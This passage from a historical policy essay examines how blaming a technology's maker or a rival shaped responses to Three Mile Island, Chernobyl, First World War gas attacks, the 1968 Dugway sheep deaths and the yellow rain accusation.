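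Relative nuclear strength is a simpler explanation than blame, and it fits the cases in which a rival was blamed at least as well. In 1949 the United States had just lost its monopoly and feared that it was about to fall behind. In 1962 it had more than 25,000 warheads and the Soviet Union, by later estimates, had a little over 3,000. After the Cuban crisis the Soviet Union, which was far behind, sped up its nuclear build-up, while the United States did not. Americans were at least as angry with Moscow in 1962 as they had been in 1949, so if blame had determined the response, the United States should have started another crash programme in 1963.

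## Nuclear power: Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

A company that runs an American nuclear plant can lose its licence, unlike the government that carried out the Castle Bravo test. When a reactor partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, nobody seriously suspected a foreign state, so the accident is a clear case of maker blame. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl is harder to classify because Western governments could blame either Soviet engineers and officials or nuclear power itself, and they did not all make the same choice.

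### Three Mile Island

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, near Middletown, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down as intended. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape as steam, but the instruments indicated that it had closed. No gauge showed whether water still covered the core. Relying on a different instrument, the operators thought the system was too full and cut back the emergency water, so the core overheated.

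The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects American reactors, estimates in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the roughly 2 million people around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem of extra radiation, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Yet more than 100,000 people fled after the governor advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave. Measured injury therefore cannot explain the response, though fear of something worse might.

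President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, the mathematician John Kemeny. In its October report, the commission agreed that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor failure into a serious accident, but it traced those mistakes to poor training, a confusing control room and a warning that never reached the plant. The warning followed a 1977 incident at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where the same kind of valve had stuck open and operators had also cut back the emergency water.

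The commission criticized the regulator just as harshly. Congress had created the NRC in 1974 to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, yet the commission found it "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that safety did not come first. The NRC could license plants without solving a problem they shared if it labelled the problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants. Congress's auditors came to a similar view in GAO's *Three Mile Island*, a review of eight investigations, reporting that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time. In Brändström and Kuipers's terms, the blame quickly moved up from the operational level.

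The NRC tightened its requirements for fire protection, valves, piping and automatic shutdown. It changed how companies trained operators and staffed control rooms, required them to report serious events immediately and made them test their emergency plans. It put at least two inspectors at every plant and set up a separate enforcement office. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police its own members. The NRC issued no new operating licence until February 1980, and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until 1985. To the industry's relief, the Kemeny Commission did not recommend a moratorium on new plants.

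Some of these reforms were under way before the accident, since the NRC had first authorised resident inspectors in 1977. Not everyone accepts that the reforms went deep. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, used the NRC's own data to argue that some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* is more favourable, arguing that the accident moved federal law and standards toward stricter safety between 1979 and 1985. But officials were also trying to streamline licensing during those years.

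Both accounts are compatible with the claim that blame shapes the response to a crisis. Restrictions increased within two years, and the government did not put more money or political effort into building reactors faster.

### The orders had already stopped

Orders for new reactors in the United States were falling years before the accident, which is often blamed for ending reactor building there. Orders peaked in 1973. In the second half of 1974, utilities deferred about half of all their nuclear projects and cancelled nine reactors because money was short and they expected demand to grow more slowly, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Over the next two years they cancelled nine more reactors than they ordered, and in 1977 they cancelled another eight. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports no new construction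 starts between 1977 and 2013, so the gap began about two years before the accident.

The accident may have stopped a recovery and killed projects that were already in trouble. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE* counts 100 reactors delayed or cancelled by 1983, nearly 45% of the capacity utilities had ever ordered. It attributes this to weak demand, financing problems and competition from coal, as well as the public reaction. In *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (2013), Nathan Hultman and Jonathan Koomey calculated that about 40% of all American reactor cancellations up to 2010 came before the accident. Many of the surviving plants opened, and by 1990 the country had commissioned more than 100 power reactors. The effect of blaming the makers is much clearer in how companies ran reactors than in how many they built.

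### Chernobyl and the two official explanations

On 26 April 1986 the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test of its electrical supply. The Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Foreigners could then blame it for the silence as well as the accident.

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to remove heat. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going. When it boiled, the steam absorbed fewer of them, so the power could rise and boil still more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. In most American reactors, the water sustains the reaction, so losing it slows the reaction.

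In August 1986 a Soviet delegation explained the accident to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency's safety advisory group, INSAG, largely accepted the explanation. Its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), better known as INSAG-1, attributed the explosion to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", made worse by features of the reactor. The delegates admitted major deficiencies in the reactor's design, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed* reported, but they left out the worst one.

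That defect was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons to stop the reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below it. When an operator lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which could briefly increase the power there. An emergency shutdown could therefore cause the surge it was meant to prevent. Soviet engineers had seen the effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983 but not corrected it.

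The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, moved the emphasis to the control rods, the void coefficient and a weak Soviet regulator. It also withdrew several charges against the operators. For example, INSAG-1 had accused them of breaking a ban on running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts of heat, but no such ban had existed. INSAG still faulted the operators for changing the test procedure on the spot and leaving the rods in a dangerous position. Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior engineer on duty that night, served four years in prison. In *How it was* (1991), he argued that the design was wholly at fault, a stronger claim than INSAG ever made.

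The Soviet government seems to have known much of this from the start. Nikolai Steinberg, who led the Soviet regulator's later inquiry, told Nuclear Engineering International that experts at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow had reviewed 13 explanations in May and June 1986 and endorsed only the one involving the control rods. The same institute then prepared the report for Vienna. Steinberg did not know why, but he suspected that the ministry responsible for the reactor had persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

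The policy matched the private explanation. By Steinberg's account, safety upgrades to the other RBMK reactors began in May and June, before the delegation blamed the operators in Vienna. Engineers later redesigned the rods, cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12 and reduced the void coefficient. Someone relying on the public explanation would have expected little more than trials of the operators and better training. Testing whether blame shapes policy in a secretive state therefore requires knowing whom its leaders blamed in private.

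### A rival's aggression and a rival's incompetence

Outside the Soviet bloc, blaming Chernobyl on Soviet design and secrecy was a form of rival blame, but it differed from blaming Moscow for the missiles in Cuba. An aggressive rival may use its capability again, which is an argument for matching it. A rival that has mishandled a dangerous machine looks less formidable, so other governments have no new reason to build faster. They may also see no reason to restrict their own companies if they believe those companies work differently. The predicted result is no increase in either acceleration or restriction.

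In the earlier worked example, this kind of blame would not change the government's estimate of the odds of an accident at home, but it might lower its estimate of the odds of falling behind. The government would still prefer to move fast unless that second estimate fell by more than 60%, so its policy would probably stay the same.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a draft review of the Chernobyl accident in 1987 and the final version, *Implications of the Accident at Chernobyl for Safety Regulation* (NUREG-1251), in April 1989. They concluded that "no immediate changes" were needed in the rules for designing or running commercial reactors. They thought American regulations had largely anticipated the causes of the accident. They argued that negative void coefficients ruled out the same kind of power surge in American reactors, and that containment buildings offered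 protection Chernobyl had lacked. They also kept the ten-mile emergency planning zone, partly because the pattern of the Soviet release was specific to the RBMK reactor design.

Yet the staff did recommend another look at operator training, accidents at low power, firefighting amid high radiation, and whether a disaster at one reactor could disable the control room of its neighbour. The accident added little to the NRC's agenda, since most of these questions were already part of its work. The review also contains some evidence of complacency at home. After Three Mile Island the NRC had required new emergency procedures, but ten years later some plants had still not introduced them, and NRC audits had found deficiencies at several others.

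Complacency is a fair description only if the distinction between Soviet and Western reactors was false or irrelevant, and much of it was real. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that a British assessment had rejected the Chernobyl type of reactor in 1977, nine years before the accident, so that judgement was not made to reassure the public about Chernobyl. Walter Marshall, the head of Britain's state electricity generator, said "the designer failed" to make the operators' work manageable. He did have an interest in separating British reactors from Soviet ones, because his organisation was waiting for permission to build a new plant at Sizewell, which the government gave in March 1987.

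The institutional failures behind Chernobyl were less specific to the Soviet Union than the reactor design was. INSAG-7 describes ignored precursors, poor communication between plants and a regulator too close to the industry, and the Kemeny Commission had made similar complaints about the United States. Human error can also occur in any country, so the Soviet account blaming reckless operators should, if anything, have worried Western regulators more than one blaming faulty rods.

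The N Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was the one large American reactor that officials could not easily say was different from Chernobyl's. It used graphite and water, had no modern containment building and made both electricity and plutonium for nuclear weapons. It belonged to the Department of Energy, so NUREG-1251 did not cover it. The Chernobyl accident led to a safety review by outside experts, after which the department shut the reactor down for improvements in January 1987. It never restarted. By 1988 the government also needed less plutonium, which helped make the closure permanent.

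France had no such reactor in its modern fleet and depended on nuclear power for about 70% of its electricity. Its nuclear officials stressed the differences in design. On 6 May 1986 the agriculture ministry announced that French territory had been completely spared because of its distance from the accident, although fallout had arrived days earlier. Critics ridiculed the government for supposedly claiming that the cloud had stopped at the border, and some of them founded an independent laboratory to measure radiation. The affair damaged trust in the authorities but did not stop the nuclear programme, and work on another reactor, at Civaux, began in 1988.

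In 1979, Soviet officials were the ones watching a rival's mistakes, at Three Mile Island. INSAG-7's foreword says the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of that accident, including those about training and learning from earlier faults, although INSAG-1 had credited Soviet designers with some improvements after reviewing it. France, by contrast, improved its instruments, control rooms, training and emergency drills, according to NucNet's *Three Mile Island Led to Sweeping and Permanent Changes*. French reactors descended from an American design, while the RBMK did not. That similarity alone could explain why the French paid more attention, so the contrast does not establish that countries learn from their allies' accidents and dismiss those of their rivals.

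The evidence supports a narrow version of the complacency argument, that blaming a rival's incompetence makes it easier to leave domestic rules alone when the rival's technology differs from one's own. The absence of a race is much weaker evidence, because nobody saw generating more nuclear electricity as a way to win the Cold War.

### What crossed the border

Soviet secrecy led to new international law. On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, an IAEA conference adopted two conventions. The Convention on Early Notification requires states to report accidents that could spread significant radiation to other countries. The Convention on Assistance sets out how states can request and provide help. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called for an international warning system in May, so Western governments could get new rules without making concessions to the Soviet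 Union.

Like the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the conventions addressed the harm that had reached other countries. But they did not limit how anyone built or ran a reactor, so they barely count as restrictions. States did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of civil nuclear plants until 1994.

### Italy and West Germany

Many Italians and West Germans rejected the idea that the danger was limited to Soviet reactors. Fallout had reached their food, and anti-nuclear campaigners argued that any reactor could fail, whoever had built it. Their blame of the makers extended to nuclear technology as a whole and to domestic companies that had played no part in the accident.

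In November 1987 Italians voted on three questions: whether to abolish the government's authority to impose nuclear sites on unwilling local councils, payments to towns that accepted power stations, and the state electricity company's right to take part in nuclear projects abroad. About 80% voted for each of the first two changes and about 72% for the third. None of the questions was about closing existing plants. The government, which had planned to build more plants before the accident, nevertheless took the result as a vote against nuclear power. By 1990 it had abandoned new construction and decided to close the remaining reactors.

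West Germany moved more slowly. Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government defended German reactors as safe and in June 1986 created a federal environment ministry responsible for nuclear safety. In August the opposition Social Democrats resolved to give up nuclear power within ten years, but a new reactor at Brokdorf started up in October. Kohl stayed in office after the January 1987 election, and no phase-out became law until 2002, under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. Within the two years Birkland uses as a measure, West Germany had mostly seen changes in party positions, whereas Italy had already held its vote.

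### Party politics and energy dependence

Governments may have chosen the explanation that suited their existing energy policy. France could hardly condemn reactors that supplied most of its electricity, while Italy could give them up much more easily.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity, 1986 | Before Chernobyl | After Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 70% | Large state programme, with orders slowing | Construction continued |
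| Sweden | 50% | Parliament had decided to phase out reactors by 2010 | In 1988, a plan to close two early, dropped in 1991 |
| West Germany | 30% | Strong protest movement, no new orders since 1982 | Main opposition party adopted a phase-out |
| United States | 17% | No construction starts since 1977 | No immediate change in commercial rules |
| Italy | 5% | More reactors planned | Referendum, then closure |

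Dependence on nuclear power fits the responses of France and Italy well. It does not fit that of Sweden, which relied on reactors for half its electricity and still planned to close two of them early. It also does not explain why the United States, with a smaller nuclear share than West Germany, saw less political change.

Party politics fills some of these gaps. Sweden had held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, after Three Mile Island. The West German Greens had been in the federal parliament since 1983, and many Social Democrats had opposed new reactors since the 1970s. Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany before Chernobyl. He attributed much of the difference in their influence to how open each political system was to challengers and how well each state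 could carry out its plans. French campaigners faced a closed system and a strong state, and had achieved little.

Ruud Koopmans and Jan Willem Duyvendak applied a similar argument to Chernobyl in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995). They compared several West European countries and found that neither the severity of the problem nor the campaigners' skill in framing it was enough to explain how much people protested. Campaigners' explanations gained ground where political conditions already favoured them. This is a serious problem for the claim that blame shapes the response to a crisis, because the politics that produced the policy also partly determined which culprit people accepted.

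Attribution still explains part of the response to Chernobyl. Italy's government was planning new reactors until the accident gave its opponents a winning argument, which party politics alone would not have produced in the spring of 1986. Zsuzsanna Csereklyei's *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (2014), a statistical study of 31 countries, found that Chernobyl reduced reactor construction worldwide, though the effect faded in some regions, while Three Mile Island had no worldwide effect. But a study of construction starts cannot separate the effect of blame from that of fear. Oil prices also collapsed early in 1986, which weakened the economic case for new reactors around the time that Chernobyl reduced political support for them.

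## Chemical weapons: Ypres, the Utah sheep deaths and yellow rain

Western governments could treat Chernobyl as a Soviet failure because their own reactors worked differently. They could not treat poison gas as a rival's failure, because both sides in the First World War were soon releasing the same chemicals. Two later cases allow a closer comparison between blaming the maker of a weapon and blaming a rival. In 1968 Americans blamed their own Army after a nerve agent killed thousands of sheep in Utah. In 1981 their government accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons for use on villagers in Southeast Asia. Both cases were relevant to whether the United States should make new chemical weapons.

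### Ypres and Loos

On the afternoon of 22 April 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres opened canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry it over the Allied trenches. World History Encyclopedia's *The Terrors of Poison Gas in WWI* puts the amount at 168 tons. Chlorine inflames the lungs until they fill with fluid, and soldiers without masks fled or suffocated. The attack left a gap about four miles wide in the Allied line, but the Germans had too few reserves nearby to exploit it.

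The Allies blamed Germany at once. In *Sir John French on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915), a dispatch to London, the British commander on the Western Front accused the Germans of flouting the rules of civilised war. Germany had promised in 1899 not to fire projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. German officials answered that canisters were not projectiles and that the French had used gas first. French soldiers had carried tear gas in 1914, but it was not meant to kill.

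Britain retaliated five months later, on 25 September 1915, at Loos in northern France. Its army used gas for the first time, releasing chlorine before the infantry attacked. In places the wind blew the gas back. The National Army Museum counts about 2,600 British casualties from the army's own gas, though very few of them died.

Deadlier chemicals followed chlorine. Phosgene, which is harder to notice, came into use by the end of 1915. In 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters the skin and eyes and can stay on the ground for days. Britain opened a research station at Porton Down in 1916, and the United States founded a Chemical Warfare Service in 1918. By the usual estimates, the armies used more than 100,000 tons of chemical agents during the war, killing about 90,000 people and injuring about a million more. But gas was never decisive, because the wind was unreliable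 and masks improved.

This is the clearest case so far of a country accelerating work on a technology after blaming a rival. Britain had no programme for lethal gas before Ypres, so the German attack almost certainly started one. But any army that had watched a new weapon empty a trench would have wanted it, whoever had broken the rules. Blame mattered more narrowly as a justification, because Britain had accepted the same ban in 1907 and Germany's guilt allowed Britain to present its own gas as a reprisal.

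### The Geneva Protocol and the taboo

At first the peace settlement kept the blame on Germany. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles described the use of poison gas as already prohibited and forbade Germany to make or import it, while the victors kept their own stocks. A country can impose this kind of ban on a rival it blames only if it has defeated that rival.

By 1918 every major army had used gas, so German wickedness could no longer explain much of its use, and people began to blame the weapon as well. Veterans came home with damaged lungs and eyes, and military writers predicted that aircraft would drop gas on cities in the next war. In 1922 five powers agreed in Washington to ban the use of gas, but France never ratified the treaty because it objected to a clause on submarines. At a Geneva conference on the arms trade in 1925, the American delegation proposed a ban on exporting gas. Countries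 without a chemical industry complained that this would leave them defenceless against those that had one. The delegates instead agreed to ban the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons, and this agreement became the Geneva Protocol.

Many governments attached reservations when they joined the Protocol. The Soviet Union considered itself bound only toward other countries that had ratified it, as Bowman (1983) explained in a briefing for the US Congress. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy used gas first, so for them the Protocol was a promise not to start a gas war. Because it left every country free to make and store the weapons, it restricted the technology much less than the public's horror of gas might suggest.

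The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it for fifty years. The Chemical Warfare Service, the chemical industry and veterans' groups such as the American Legion campaigned against it. They argued that gas killed a smaller share of its victims than shells did, and that no enemy would keep such a promise in a major war. In December 1926 the treaty's supporters in the Senate, who needed a two-thirds majority, withdrew it without a vote. The Senate had approved the Washington treaty without dissent four years earlier. Since then the makers of gas had organised, though the public had not become noticeably more accepting of it.

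Despite this weak law, most people continued to regard gas as worse than other weapons. In BackStory's interview *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, the political scientist Richard Price attributed the taboo more to history than to law. He argued that people grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombing but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. The longer armies went without using gas, the more people believed that nobody should ever use it. Price thought that even governments that used gas had strengthened the taboo by refusing to admit doing so.

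Fear of retaliation is the obvious alternative explanation, especially for the Second World War, when Germany, Britain and the United States all held large stocks but never used them in battle against one another. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence cannot explain the record by itself. The end of the Pacific war supports them, because American forces did not use gas against soldiers dug into caves even though Japan could do little to retaliate by 1945. People who object to a weapon no matter who holds it can also turn against their own army for having it.

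### The Utah sheep deaths

VX is an oily nerve agent that stops muscles from relaxing, and a drop on the skin can kill a person. On 13 March 1968 a jet sprayed it over Dugway Proving Ground, the Army's test site in the Utah desert, and sheep began dying in Skull Valley, outside the boundary. *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026) puts the toll at roughly 6,400 sheep, plus another 600 too sick to save. Dugway officials denied for a week that they had tested chemical weapons at the time, until Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a military document that contradicted them. Scientists from the National Communicable Disease Center then found a chemical identical to the Army's VX in samples from the area.

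Nobody accused a foreign state. The Army paid the ranchers but did not formally accept responsibility, and some supporters of chemical weapons never accepted the finding. *Deterring Chemical War*, a 1983 paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the evidence "shaky" fifteen years after the deaths.

Utah History to Go's *Chemical Weapons Testing Created Controversy at Dugway* describes the sheep deaths as a turning point in the military's public relations there. The national response was slower. According to Smithsonian Magazine, most Americans did not know that the country stockpiled chemical weapons, let alone that the Army tested and transported them. Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from New York, took up the subject after seeing an NBC report about the sheep. The hearings he instigated began in May 1969, fourteen months after the deaths.

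By then Congress was also worried about an Army plan to send 27,000 tons of poison gas by rail from Colorado to the East Coast and sink it in the Atlantic. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record, a senator named this plan and the sheep deaths as the two major incidents behind the growing complaints. In July, nerve agent leaked at an American depot on Okinawa and made about two dozen people ill.

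Congress responded in a defence bill that became law on 19 November 1969. The law cut off money for transporting lethal agents or testing them in the open air unless the Secretary of Defense found the work necessary for national security. The Pentagon also had to submit its safety plans to federal health officials and notify Congress. A law passed the next year tightened these limits. The Heritage Foundation describes that law as a ban on open-air testing.

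On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon went further by renouncing biological weapons altogether and ordering the destruction of the American stocks. He repeated the existing promise not to use lethal chemical weapons first, extended it to incapacitating chemicals, and said he would send the Geneva Protocol back to the Senate.

The sheep deaths explain the law much better than they explain Nixon's statement. Congress regulated open-air testing and transport, the activities that had alarmed people in Utah and along the railway. Nixon kept the nerve agents that had killed the sheep, and his largest concession was on biological weapons, which had played no part in the deaths.

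The Vietnam War also helps explain why Nixon endorsed the Geneva Protocol. American forces were using tear gas and herbicides there, and scientists at home and governments abroad complained that this violated the treaty. Nixon answered part of that criticism by endorsing it, but his administration insisted that the ban did not cover tear gas or herbicides. The dispute over this exception delayed ratification until 1975, after American troops had left Vietnam.

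The decision on biological weapons came most directly from a policy review that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird requested in the spring of 1969 and the White House ordered in May, the month the hearings began. Officials doubted that the weapons would work reliably in battle, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by giving up biological ones. The review took place amid the Vietnam War, new international proposals for a ban, and public alarm about the sheep. The Heritage Foundation's paper offers another motive, that Nixon mistakenly believed the Soviet Union seriously wanted a ban. Its author was arguing for new chemical weapons and had an interest in making the earlier restraint look naive.

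Accounts also differ over who stopped chemical weapons production. The Los Angeles Times' *Hitting a Nerve* (1985) credits Nixon. The Heritage Foundation's paper instead says that the Army stopped making the existing design to calm public fears and meant to resume with a safer one. If so, the sheep deaths affected production more than Nixon's statement alone would suggest.

Either way, restrictions on chemical weapons tightened within two years, and development did not accelerate. Blaming the maker had not had that effect in the two years after the Castle Bravo nuclear test, although the maker was also the American government. The people harmed in Utah were Americans represented by a senator, unlike the Marshall Islanders. The new limits were also less of a threat to American defence, which depended on nuclear weapons but not on open-air tests of VX. According to the Heritage Foundation,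 annual spending on chemical warfare programmes fell from $145.5 million in 1972 to $111 million in 1978.

The safer design was the binary weapon, which keeps two fairly harmless chemicals apart and mixes them into a nerve agent only after the shell leaves the gun or the bomb leaves the aircraft. This removed much of the danger of storage and transport that people had learned about in 1969, similar to how moving nuclear tests underground after 1963 had removed most of the fallout without ending the tests. In its 1975 budget, the Army asked for money to build a binary plant in Arkansas, but Congress refused.

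### The yellow rain accusation

In a speech in West Berlin on 13 September 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced "physical evidence" that the Soviet Union's allies had used toxins in Southeast Asia. The toxins were trichothecenes, which certain moulds produce. Refugees from Laos, most of them Hmong, had described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people vomit blood. Using such toxins would have violated the Geneva Protocol, and making them would have violated the 1972 treaty banning biological and toxin weapons.

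American officials had blamed Moscow before Haig did. The Carter administration protested to the Soviet Union, Laos and Vietnam in 1979, according to *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001). In August 1980 the administration published 125 pages of press reports and declassified intelligence. Haig added the laboratory finding, which made the refugees' stories look like evidence of a treaty violation.

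Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987), in *Yellow Rain*, used declassified documents to show that the finding rested on only a leaf and stem from Cambodia, tested once by a university laboratory in Minnesota. Army intelligence staff thought it unwise to publish the result before anyone had confirmed it. Richard Burt, the State Department official responsible for military affairs, advised Haig to keep it from the press for a while to secure "the maximum impact from this issue", and Haig gave his speech ten days later.

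More evidence soon seemed to support him. The Minnesota laboratory reported trichothecenes in other samples, including blood and urine from people who said they had survived attacks. Canada, Britain and France publicly endorsed the charge. Bowman, writing for Congress in September 1983, called the evidence for chemical and toxin attacks "very strong" but noted that many observers remained unconvinced.

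The first serious problem with the accusation emerged in January 1982, when a British government scientist examined some of the yellow material under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. Scientists eventually examined at least 100 other samples, and all of them were mostly pollen too. American officials proposed that the Soviet Union had added pollen to help the poison lodge in the lungs. But the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, the mixture differed even between spots on the same leaf, and the grains were hollow, as if an insect had digested them. Thomas Seeley, a Yale biologist, recognised from the description that the material was bee droppings. In March 1984 he, the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson and a Thai colleague watched wild honeybees in Thailand fly out together, too high to see easily, and cover an acre or more with yellow spots.

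The laboratory evidence also proved unreliable. Meselson and Robinson (2008) report in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that the US Army tested 251 environmental samples and found trichothecenes in none. Britain's chemical defence centre at Porton Down found none in about 70 samples. Neither the Army nor Porton Down found any toxin in its portion of the yellow powder from Laos that had given the highest reading in Minnesota. A 1987 American military intelligence report listed 146 people whose blood and urine had served as a comparison. The Minnesota laboratory had reported toxins in 24 of them, so a positive test was poor evidence of an attack.

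Witnesses were the third source of evidence. Early interviewers had mostly selected refugees who said they had seen an attack. A joint team from the State and Defense Departments began checking these accounts in late 1983 and found that some were secondhand. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly happened, said he had never seen one. In 1985 the team told Washington that the information on the Hmong was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion, but the government did not publish this assessment.

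Supporters of the charge had some reasonable replies. They argued that the toxins might have broken down before the government laboratories tested the samples, and a Navy researcher found that trichothecenes on leaves could disappear within a week. They also asked why bee droppings would frighten people only where Soviet-backed forces were fighting rebels. The critics pointed out that villagers in eastern China had mistaken bee droppings for poison from aircraft in 1976, when there was no war there. People under bombardment, many of them ill, had even more reason to make the same mistake.

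The toxin charge is very probably false. Meselson and Robinson were parties to the dispute, but most of the tests that undercut the charge came from laboratories of the United States and its allies. Proving that nobody in Laos or Cambodia used any lethal chemical is harder. Meselson and Robinson conclude that nobody used anything beyond riot-control agents, whereas Tucker considers the question unresolved. No one recovered a chemical munition from either country. By Tucker's account, the United States had still not withdrawn the charge about Southeast Asia twenty years after the speech.

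### Nerve gas in Congress

Errors in the evidence could affect policy only once politicians learned about them. For several years after Haig's speech, many people in Washington thought the Soviet Union was guilty. In February 1984 the Wall Street Journal's editorial page declared the debate closed "among men of affairs". If blaming a rival leads a country to speed up its own weapons development, one would expect Congress to have voted for new chemical weapons during this period.

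The binary weapons programme had begun to restart before Haig's speech. The Carter administration had not asked for the weapons, but members of Congress revived the project, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Chemical Warfare* (1981) records a hearing on 4 September 1980. Two weeks later, The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (2)* (1980) reported that the House had approved $19 million for equipment for the Arkansas plant and the Senate $3.5 million to build it. Congress added $20 million in the first half of 1981. Haig's laboratory finding therefore cannot explain why the programme restarted. The earlier accusations may have helped, as did the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and a longer-standing fear of Soviet chemical forces in Europe.

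Even with a plant, the government could not produce binary chemical weapons until the president certified that production was essential to the national interest, under a 1970s law preserved in the U.S. Code's *Lethal binary chemical munitions* (2020). President Ronald Reagan certified this on 8 February 1982, and six weeks later Haig sent Congress a detailed report on toxin warfare. The Senate then narrowly backed $54 million to make the weapons. One opponent, George Mitchell of Maine, argued in the Congressional Record that they were "neither needed nor even as efficient as their proponents claim". The House removed the money, and the final bill did not restore it.

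The administration lost again in 1983. The House voted 216 to 202 against an amendment to keep some of the money, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 186* (1983). The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate backs request for making nerve gas* reports that the Senate approved production only because Vice President George Bush broke a tie. Congress did not fund production that year or the next. It approved money for masks, suits and other protection each time, so lawmakers who feared Soviet chemical weapons could respond without building more American ones.

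This is poor evidence that the accusation changed many votes. It could still have changed a few. Eight members changing sides in June 1983 would have reversed the House's decision, and the refusals might have come by wider margins if nobody had mentioned yellow rain.

The rise in spending supports the claim less than it first appears to. By the Heritage Foundation's figures, funding for all chemical warfare programmes rose from $259 million in fiscal 1981 to $532 million in 1982 and $705 million in 1983. But the administration had proposed the 1982 increase before Haig's speech, and it planned to spend about 70% of the programme's money on protection and only about a tenth on new munitions.

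Congress agreed to the weapons in 1985, when the scientific case against the Soviet Union was already weakening. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in May to keep $163 million for them. Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves $163 Million for New Nerve Gas* (1985) reports that supporters called the old weapons nearly worthless or too dangerous to move and said the new ones would be safer to handle, which turned the fears of 1969 into a reason to build. In June the House accepted production with conditions. A presidential commission had just recommended binary weapons. Its chairman, Walter Stoessel, was a former deputy secretary of state who had publicly accused the Soviet Union of gassing more than 3,000 Afghans. Iraq had also begun using chemical weapons against Iran, which made the threat easier to believe without any evidence from Laos.

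The House hesitated again in August 1986, voting 210 to 209 to delay procurement until October 1987, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 750* (1986). A compromise with the Senate allowed limited production, and the House upheld it by 230 to 191 in May 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times article *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*. That August, the Los Angeles Times (1987) described the declassified documents in which the government's own scientists doubted the yellow rain charge. Reagan sent Congress the final certification in October, and the plant began production in December, eighteen years after the United States stopped making nerve gas.

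Some critics believed the administration had invented the charge to justify these weapons. Tucker reports that Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, told the Senate in 1991 that politics had distorted the agency's work on yellow rain. The administration probably did not invent the charge, because Carter's officials had made similar accusations without asking for binary weapons, and many of the people investigating the reports seem to have believed them. But there is good evidence that the charge, even if officials believed it, served a programme its supporters already wanted. The Heritage Foundation's paper cited Soviet use of chemical weapons in Afghanistan as one reason for Reagan's programme, and Burt's memorandum shows that the State Department planned the announcement for effect.

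### The treaty proposal of 1984

The same administration also proposed a ban on making or possessing chemical weapons. Bush presented the draft treaty in Geneva in April 1984, less than a year after his tie-breaking vote for nerve gas. If the strong form of the claim were true, a government that blamed a rival would not propose such a ban. But the accusation also gave Washington an argument for strict inspection. Existing treaties had no effective way to investigate a suspected violation, so the draft required inspections at short notice, with no right to refuse.

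Sceptics suspected that the administration had chosen terms Moscow would reject, so that Congress would blame the Soviet Union for the failure of the talks and pay for the weapons. Soviet negotiators complained that the draft would open their state-owned factories to inspectors while sparing private American firms. The administration maintained that new weapons would give Moscow a reason to negotiate, but opponents of the binary programme thought the weapons would damage the talks.

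In August 1987, before the American plant had started production, the Soviet Union agreed in principle to inspections it could not refuse. By December the draft treaty allowed inspectors to arrive within 48 hours of a request, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American weapons may have added some pressure, but the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was also accepting intrusive inspection in nuclear talks then. In 1990 the two countries agreed to stop making chemical weapons, and the United States closed its binary programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession as well as use, opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. Its procedures for investigating alleged attacks give inspectors access to the sites, hospitals and refugee camps.

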